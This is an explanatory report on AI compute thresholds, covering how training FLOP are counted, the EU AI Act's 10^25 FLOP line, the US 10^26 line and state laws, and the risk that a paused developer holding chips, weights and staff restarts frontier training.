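# Compute thresholds for AI, and the risk that a paused developer restarts frontier training

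## What compute thresholds measure and what a paused developer keeps

A compute threshold is an amount of computing, set by lawmakers or treaty drafters, above which an AI developer must submit reports or safety tests to a regulator, or must stop. The first to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set another at $10^{25}$ operations of training per model. These rules suit a developer that keeps training larger models much better than one that has stopped training but still has its chips, models and staff, and could restart whenever it chose.

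### Counting training compute

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the code that applies them. Training adjusts these numbers little by little as the model processes data, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of this arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

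FLOP, the total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number a chip performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, the chip would perform about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

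Developers in the European Union have official instructions for the count, in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). There the European Commission describes two methods. One starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the duration of the run in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of a chip in FLOP/s, and $U$ the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and from one another. *Estimation*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

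The other method starts from the model:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments the model trains on. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* shows where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding 4. The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, Epoch AI counts only that fraction.

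One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The second formula gives $6 \times 3.8 \times 10^{9} \times 3.3 \times 10^{12}$, or about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Suppose the developer trained it on 100 Nvidia H100 chips for 22 days at 40 per cent utilisation (these figures are invented). An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and 22 days is about 1.9 million seconds, so the first formula gives $100 \times 1.9 \times 10^{6} \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4$, which is also about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

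The match depends on the 40 per cent utilisation figure. The same cluster would perform $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and $9.4 \times 10^{22}$ at 50 per cent, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the necessary details. The European Commission allows an error of 30 per cent in either direction.

Utilisation can also change a policy argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, 16 H100s would need 730 days, or two years, to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. That is true only if the chips run at peak speed. At 40 per cent utilisation they would need five years.

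People also disagree about which operations belong in the total. Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first large run, rather than the post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) that follows. The EU counts both. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent when they wrote, and downstream developers do it so often that re-measuring each time would be a burden. Yet they also report that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A paused developer already has pre-trained models, so post-training is how it can make progress with the least compute, and a rule that counts only pre-training would leave that progress out.

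### Why regulators count inputs

Regulators would like to limit dangerous capability, and MIRI concedes that a threshold on capability itself would be ideal. But nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and has its own reasons to do so carefully, since a frontier run occupies tens of thousands of chips and costs many millions of dollars.

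Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud provider can verify a customer's usage without seeing the model's design or training data, whereas testing capabilities may require access to both. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judge that compute is perhaps the easiest major input to adjust verifiably. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms.

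Training compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these links is exact, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy". MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and believes the recent rate is faster. At a factor of three, after two years of progress, a developer could match today's models with a ninth of the operations. A FLOP limit set at the start of a pause therefore allows more capable models as algorithms improve, so MIRI's draft also restricts research on algorithms.

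### What a threshold attaches to, and what it does

A compute threshold can apply to a training run, a stock of chips or a company. A training-run threshold is based on the run's total FLOP, and the duties it triggers often apply to the resulting model. A chip-stock threshold is based on the hardware an actor holds, regardless of its use. Drafters often state it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same processing performance. Executive Order 14110 included a rule of this type for large clusters, alongside its better-known threshold for training runs. Heim and Koessler note that the cluster rule applied to merely possessing equipment, which can run models for users as well as train them. A company threshold is based on the developer itself, for instance its revenue or its yearly spending on computing.

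These thresholds respond differently when a developer pauses training but keeps all its resources. A run threshold registers zero. Duties on the developer's earlier models may continue, but they give no measure of its next run. A chip-stock threshold registers the same amount as before the pause, which is useful, but it does not distinguish a cluster serving customers from one available for training. A company threshold still applies while existing models bring in revenue, unless it is based on training expenditure, which falls when the runs stop. It identifies a firm for the regulator to watch but does not estimate how fast that firm could resume training.

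Thresholds also differ in their legal effect. A trigger imposes duties, such as notifying an authority or testing a model, but leaves the activity legal, while a cap forbids it. MIRI proposes both. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need a declaration and prior approval, and runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal.

Researchers disagree about whether so rough a measure can justify a cap. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and more provisional the duties should be, so they would use compute thresholds as a first filter and let capability tests decide what safeguards a developer owes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same view. MIRI supports a cap because nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system needs. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible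 thing is to brake hard. Much of the disagreement is about whether regulators would still have time to act after finding that a trained model is dangerous. A filter is enough if they can test a new model and contain it, but otherwise only a limit that applies before training would help.

### What survives a halt

In the hardware formula, $N$ and $H$ describe the hardware a developer owns, while $L$ and $U$ describe how it uses that hardware. A halt brings $L$, and therefore the product $C$, to zero. It does not reduce $N$ or $H$, and $N$ may even grow as chips ordered earlier arrive. The central difficulty with limits on training runs is that $C$ is zero when no run takes place, whether the developer has scrapped its clusters or turned them to other work.

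Dormant capability means everything that could support frontier training and is not doing so at present. Reactivation risk is the risk that its owner resumes before others can respond. A developer that halts and gives nothing up keeps at least the following:

- Chips, already installed and networked in data centres. They need not stand idle. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, divides a lab's computing among customers, capability research and safety research, and all of these draw on the same chips. A lab can stop training, go on selling access to its models, and move the chips back later.
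- Power contracts, with the grid connections and cooling that go with them. A halt in training does not cancel them.
- Weights and checkpoints, that is, the finished models and the saved intermediate states from which an interrupted run can continue. Post-training can start from these at once. The existing models also help the staff to write code and run experiments for the next one.
- Data and training environments: filtered text, material that earlier models generated, and the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. Under the European Commission's rules the computing that produced private synthetic data counts towards a model's total once a developer trains on that data. Until then a growing store of it belongs to no run.
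- Code, including the software that spreads one run over thousands of chips and recovers from failures, and any unpublished improvements in training methods.
- Staff, who remember what worked and what failed. Here the usual accounting has a gap even in busy times, because the Commission leaves out computing that improves a model only through lessons people learnt from experiments.

A developer that keeps 100,000 H100s and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation can perform $10^{24}$ FLOP, the whole of MIRI's cap, in about seven hours. It can reach $10^{25}$ in about three days and $10^{26}$ in about a month. These times cover only the runs themselves. The time needed to get a run going again has to be calculated separately.

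Chips would be harder for a paused developer to replace than model weights. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for advanced chips, about 60 a year. An actor that had surrendered its chips could therefore hardly rebuild its stock in secret. Deleting weights achieves less, because the developer could restart from the best models that anyone can download, which the essay puts six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Limits on chips and limits on models can also substitute for each other. A pause that permits a stronger model and fewer chips might be about as safe as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. This ratio is the essay's illustration and isn't based on measurement.

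Measurements are scarce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists among its open questions how long an actor would need to produce chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability from different starting points, and which computing would need monitoring once a halt has begun.

### Restart, breakout, catch-up and the window for a response

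Suppose two rival developers have paused frontier training under an agreement, and one is ahead. On 1 January the one behind secretly decides to resume. By 1 March it has moved its chips from serving customers to training and started a frontier-scale run, so its restart time is two months. On 1 October it catches up with the leader, which is still paused, so its catch-up time is nine months. On the following 1 January it reaches the capability the agreement is meant to prevent, so its breakout time is twelve months.

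The leader would need three months to restart its own programme, so it would have to learn of the breach by 1 July to keep its lead. The response window, the period in which others can still respond effectively to a secret advance, is therefore six months. An inspector's report in August would arrive before the leader was overtaken, but too late to prevent it.

Gan calculates the window in the same way, as catch-up time minus the time the honest side needs to restart. His worked example sets that restart delay to zero and assumes that the cheating follower resumes at full speed on the day it decides to. A delay on the cheating side would lengthen the window, and a delay on the honest side would shorten it. Idle chips and a team that has stayed in practice therefore make a breach quicker, but they also make the threat to restart in response credible, and in Gan's model that threat is what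 deters the breach.

The literature discusses reactivation mostly under the names breakout, catch-up and overhang. "Breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where negotiators of the Iran deal wanted to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. *AI breakout time* proposes defining a whole AI pause the same way, by how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. It recommends two to three years, because an estimate of three years could turn out to be one, and slow institutions need about a year to respond. The author wrote it in a hurry before a summit and presents these figures as judgement. "Catch-up", the term used in Gan's economics, compares two actors.

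"Compute overhang" is the computing capacity that builds up unused for training during a pause and that a developer can apply all at once when the pause ends. It matters even if nobody cheats, because agreements expire or are replaced by new terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds it unclear which conditions should govern relaxing such limits. It recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start of that period specifies the conditions for safe development.

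The danger posed by the overhang is uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing left unused under an agreement could lead to a very fast advance once the agreement ends. In the paper's own model, a pause lowers total risk if it begins before month 12.8 of the model's timeline, and raises it if it begins later. A lab that resumes with more computing than it had before passes through the later, riskier stages faster, so it spends less time exposed to each. If the pause begins early enough, this saving outweighs the danger of holding the existing model for longer. The favourable result assumes that the danger of training rises only in proportion to its speed. If danger rises more steeply, the faster catch-up after a pause could add risk.

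## The European Union's 10^25 FLOP line

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It imposes extra duties on providers whose models present "systemic risk". A provider is the company or other body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The simplest test for systemic risk is whether training the model took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

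### The presumption and the duties behind it

Article 51 of the Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish directly, the article presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise.

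Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model crosses the line or it becomes known that it will. Providers can give notice before training because, as Recital 112 explains, developers plan large runs and allocate the computing well in advance.

When it gives notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may argue in particular that the model falls short of the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from when the model crossed the line.

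The duties are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. According to the FAQ, the Commission enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Crossing the line triggers these duties, but the line does not cap training compute, and no provider needs permission to train.

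The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. In principle, designation corrects many of the line's errors, but the Commission has to know that the model exists and have some idea of what it can do.

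The choice of $10^{25}$ reflects the largest models of the time, not an estimate of the compute at which models become dangerous. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the line is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model that meets it costs tens of millions of euros. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) lists four models above the line for that year. The largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, five times the line.

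Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, which doesn't need a new law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026. In the consolidated text of 27 July, Article 51 is unamended and the threshold is still $10^{25}$.

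### The lower line and the one-third rule

Only general-purpose models can be classified as posing systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. An annex explains how to count training compute. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

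The lower number also comes from existing models. It is roughly the compute developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The Commission had proposed a different value in its consultation, but dropped it because several of the reference examples below $10^{23}$ were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

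The $10^{23}$ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models has exceptions. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, and a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for those with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The company's duties as a provider cover only the modification, and include documenting the changes and the new training data.

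Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Under the one-third criterion, a modifier would become a provider only after adding almost $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about a year at 40 per cent utilisation. Nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model falls below this threshold, as the Commission intended. But an actor that had deleted its own weights could resume from a downloaded model, add a quarter of the original's compute, and stay outside the indicative criterion.

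The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, explains that a provider's own later changes are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model. Further training therefore adds to the existing model's total compute. If that total is already above $10^{25}$ FLOP, no higher compute threshold applies.

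### What goes into the cumulative total

The term "cumulative" compute leaves open what to count, since developers also use compute to run experiments, generate data and run other models that help with training. A recital of the Act includes activities intended to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts to work out the details. Their study, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), represents their own views, not the Commission's.

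Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, as well as computation that creates training inputs tailored to the model's current state. The second kind made up most of the training computation for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learnt the board game Go by playing against itself. During training, it used about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP of search to choose each move, but only about $10^{11}$ FLOP to learn from that move. Counting only parameter updates would have included about 0.2 per cent of this computation.

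Language models now also learn partly from their own attempts at tasks, so their totals could have the same gap. The study would leave out discarded experiments. It would also leave out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, because the data's value does not depend on one model and auditors would struggle to trace it. Here the study differs from both the recital and the Commission's guidelines.

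The study recommends that developers estimate compute with both the hardware formula and the parameter formula, then report the geometric mean (the square root of the product). In 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Suppose a developer gets $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP from its hardware records and $0.8 \times 10^{25}$ from its parameters and data. The geometric mean is about $0.98 \times 10^{25}$, just below the line. The choice of method can therefore decide how a model close to $10^{25}$ FLOP is classified, though this matters little if the line itself is only accurate to a factor of ten.

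Developers could also skip detailed tracking of smaller operations if these together made up less than 20 per cent of the total. The limit was set at 20 per cent because that roughly matches the measurement error that remains after averaging. This is reasonable for measuring compute but less so for measuring capability, because the reinforcement learning that taught the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to reason took about 20 per cent of its compute, right at the limit.

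Training steps that use much less compute can matter too. The study examines Tülu 405B, an open model that the research institute AllenAI built on Llama. One late stage, which trained the model to prefer the better of two answers, raised its average benchmark score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2. This stage took about $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the $4 \times 10^{25}$ used to train the original Llama model. Because such techniques can significantly improve particular capabilities relevant to systemic risk, the study proposes letting the regulator demand a full account of any technique it is worried about.

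They recommend raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP. They think $10^{25}$ captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would prefer regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on how many models exceed it, what recent models can do and how far algorithms have improved. Another option they discuss is a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

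### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to alert regulators to models that might cause large-scale harm and to make the developers of those models invest in understanding the risks. They accept that capability tests and direct estimates of risk are better guides, but tests come too late for a first filter, estimates of risk are hard to make, and nobody knows before release how many people will use a model. Besides being easy to count, compute is hard to game, because for a given algorithm a developer that uses less of it to avoid the rule will usually get a weaker model.

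Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab Cohere For AI, argued against such thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere drew on her essay in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers. Cohere develops language models and so has a commercial interest in how regulators select models for scrutiny. *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that thresholds work well in fields such as medicine, where low birth weight has a well-documented link to infant harm, but that the link between compute and harm is uncertain, because more compute need not produce more capability and more capability need not produce more risk.

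Some of the primer's evidence for the first of these claims is weak. In one of its examples, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to recognise cats in images, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips. Graphics chips perform far more operations per second than ordinary cores, so the example shows that the task needed less hardware, but not necessarily fewer FLOP.

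The primer also points out that many models with fewer than 13 billion parameters match or outperform larger ones. But this compares parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about twice as much as training a 176-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens.

The better evidence is that developers can improve a model in many ways without a matching increase in compute, including cleaner data, fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning, access to tools and new architectures. Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually and that regulators can change the threshold. They add that Hooker overlooks how lawmakers use the thresholds in practice, mostly to require notification and further examination.

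This reply works better for pre-training than for what has happened since. In 2024 Heim and Koessler saw no empirical basis for counting post-training compute. A year later Heim co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which counts it and reports that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. The study also says its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

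Cohere argues that a model's risk depends on its training data, the safety work done on it and the setting in which people use it, and that FLOP measure none of these. The reply is that a compute threshold is only a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The Act fits this description fairly well, since a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. Cohere's remaining worry is that regulators may spend their limited time on large models that are no more dangerous than the small ones they pass over. The power to designate smaller models helps only if regulators have time left to examine them.

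When the primer appeared in July 2024, one of its objections was already out of date. The objection was that the rules would overlook present risks because existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. But four models had passed the EU's line by the end of 2023, and 24 had by the end of 2024.

Experts outside this dispute are also divided. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. The resulting paper, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a project of the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, found wide agreement that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, but disagreement about what role it should have.

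The participants also generally agreed that thresholds need a justification, but did not agree on what would count as one. For compute, the survey's statements included basing the number on the compute of existing models, which is how the EU chose $10^{25}$, and deriving it from scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and model performance. Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey never asked whether thresholds were appropriate, and so may have suggested that they were. The lack of consensus is more telling because the questions may have nudged participants towards accepting thresholds.

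### How a fixed line ages

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Developers use more compute, so more models exceed it. Algorithms also improve, so developers can build models as capable as those of 2023 with less compute than the threshold.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. They project the world's total computing for AI, assign part of it to training models for release, and divide that part among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. They ran this calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median for the end of each year, with the range containing 90 per cent of the results in brackets.

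| End of year | Models above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Models above $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The total rises by a larger number each year, although its percentage growth slows. How far to trust it depends on four assumptions:

- Computing for AI grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. One source gave 3.4 and the historical data gave 6.3. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher, and they call this weighting subjective.
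- Training for released models takes 40 per cent of that computing in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent afterwards. A model by Epoch AI has training at 90 per cent in 2024 and still at 70 per cent in 2028, which would push the count up.
- Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest take about 90 per cent of training compute, as they did in 2023.
- The largest model takes somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent of the year's training compute. A low share leaves room for many developers at the top, and changes the results considerably.

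The authors also tested the method on past years, and the 90 per cent ranges contained every count from 2020 to 2023. This is only limited support, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years, and three of the four years had no models above $10^{25}$ FLOP. The result for 2024 is better evidence because they left that year out of the fit. They predicted 23 models and the observed count was 24, though they used the known size of that year's largest model.

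By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI had counted 30 models above the line, six of them from the previous two months. At that rate of three a month, the count would have reached about 55 by December, which is above the median but within the range.

The forecast differs from the number of models subject to the Act because it includes, for example, models that developers release only in China, and leaves out modifications that might make someone else a provider. The underlying database covers only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. With those reservations, a regulator could reasonably plan for well over a hundred models above the line by the end of 2028.

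Raising the line to $10^{26}$ would help only briefly. The median forecast for the number of models above it exceeds the Joint Research Centre study's target of 10 to 20 during 2026 and reaches 81 in 2028. A line at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run would work better, covering a median of 14 to 16 new models each year. But this approach relies on the largest runs producing the models most worth examining. Epoch AI has found that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released earlier that year. A line between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

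A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would also stop rising if every leading developer paused. Algorithms could keep improving, so runs below the threshold could produce increasingly capable models.

How quickly training methods improve is uncertain. MIRI cites a factor of about 3 a year, but other estimates are about 6 and between 16 and 60. If the yearly factor is $g$, after two years a developer needs $1/g^2$ of the original compute to train an equally capable model. The next table applies this to a model that first took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform that much computation.

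| Yearly factor | Compute for the same capability after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 32 days |
| 6 | $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 8 days |
| 16 | $3.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | 27 hours |
| 60 | $2.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP | 2 hours |

If training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, the model's compute no longer triggers the systemic-risk presumption but is still well above $10^{23}$ FLOP. At a factor of 16 or more, it also falls below $10^{23}$ FLOP, so it would no longer suggest that the model was general-purpose. After two years at a factor of 3, a run just under $10^{25}$ FLOP would be equivalent to $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the original training methods. At a factor of 60, it would be equivalent to $3.6 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP.

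The highest rates are more plausible for catching up with an old model than for advancing the frontier, because a developer that is catching up can train on the output of stronger models. A paused developer with access to stronger models could do the same.

Whether the Commission should raise or lower the line depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the line as those models improve. If the number stays where it is, more providers will be able to argue that their model is far behind the leaders, and this rebuttal, which the Act treats as exceptional, could become routine. If the purpose is to guard against a particular dangerous capability, the line would have to fall, however advanced other models become, because the compute needed to reach that capability keeps falling.

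### If a provider stopped training

Suppose a provider has one model above the line, halts all training, keeps 100,000 H100s and goes on selling access to the model. It must still keep the model's documentation up to date, report serious incidents and protect the weights. But Articles 51 and 52 do not require it to report the halt or the chips, because their duties apply to models. The designation criteria in Annex XIII do not include a provider's unused computing power either.

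The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can still request technical documentation of the computational resources used in training. Erben and colleagues recommend that notifications also give the number and type of chips, the length of the run and the expected utilisation. These details would describe the cluster used for the last run, but not any chips added afterwards.

The study also suggests that regulators keep a database of large clusters and their owners to help find undeclared training runs. The database would continue to record chips during a halt if someone kept it up to date. Cloud companies could provide more information about their customers, but the study finds it unclear whether the Act gives anyone the legal authority to demand it.

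If the provider resumed by post-training its existing model, it would not cross a new threshold. If it started a new model, its cluster could perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in about three days. The provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after it knows the model will cross the threshold. A provider that decided on a Monday to train a new model could therefore cross the threshold by the weekend and notify the Commission the following week, although it would have to explain why it had not done so sooner.

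Erben and colleagues propose that a developer first give notice when it commits the computing power, which they put at three to four weeks before training. A developer that has kept its cluster, code and staff may need much less time to prepare. It might not have to give notice of a new model used only for its own research, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. However, the Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when the model is essential to a service for customers.

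## The United States' 10^26 FLOP line and its state laws

The American threshold for training compute is $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the EU's. President Biden introduced it in a 2023 executive order that is no longer in effect, and California, New York and Illinois have since written the same number into law. The order covered models and the clusters that could train them. The state laws instead cover companies that have trained a model above the threshold, and place their heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

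### Three lines in one order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, in the text published by the Federal Register (2023), instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The Secretary was to define which models and clusters the reports would cover. Until then, three interim lines applied:

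- For general models, the line was more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count too, a developer gains nothing by switching to whole-number arithmetic.
- For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA, it was more than $10^{23}$ operations.
- For computing clusters, it was a theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations per second for training AI. The machines had to be in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

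The order gives no reasoning for these numbers. The general threshold was about twice the compute of the largest known training run of 2023, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found no known model above it at the end of 2024. The American threshold would have given the government notice of the next generation of models, whereas the EU's covered models that already existed.

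The biological line is a thousand times lower than the general line. A developer using 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach the biological line in about three days and the general line in about eight years. Elsewhere the order commissions a study of the biosecurity risks of models trained on biological data, which suggests that concern about these risks led to the lower line. A model can be dangerous in one field without being large or generally capable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, notes that systems trained on hazardous data can be dangerous even if they score poorly on general benchmarks.

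The cluster line is a speed, in FLOP/s, and corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. It covered machines that could cross the general line in about a month, though the drafters may not have calculated it this way.

Developers had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Secretary had not yet replaced the interim thresholds when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote.

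### Why legislators added money

California had tried to legislate while the order was still in force. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, at first covered any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A May draft also covered models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. As algorithms improved, that draft would have covered smaller training runs.

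The final bill dropped this clause and added a cost test. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the computing now also had to cost more than $100 million. The developer would value it at average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not count only the electricity. If $p$ is the price of one operation in dollars, the bill would have covered a model whose training compute $C$ satisfied:

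$$C > \max\left(10^{26},\ \frac{10^{8}}{p}\right)$$

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a $10^{26}$ FLOP run cost about $100 million, so the compute and cost tests roughly coincided in 2024. If the price of computing then halved, the effective threshold would rise to $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The cost test therefore worked against the purpose of the May draft, because cheaper computing would have raised the threshold while better algorithms let developers get more capability from each operation.

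Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he asked whether the state should use cost and computation to decide which models to regulate, or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Exactly a year later California enacted SB 53, which kept the $10^{26}$ line and replaced the training-cost test with a test of company revenue.

Part of the reason is in the new law's findings, which say that the legislature wanted warning of risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million as one of several changes made to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy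 and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Another change removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold that combined $10^{26}$ operations with a $100 million training cost, according to a client alert on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced the cost test with California's definitions.

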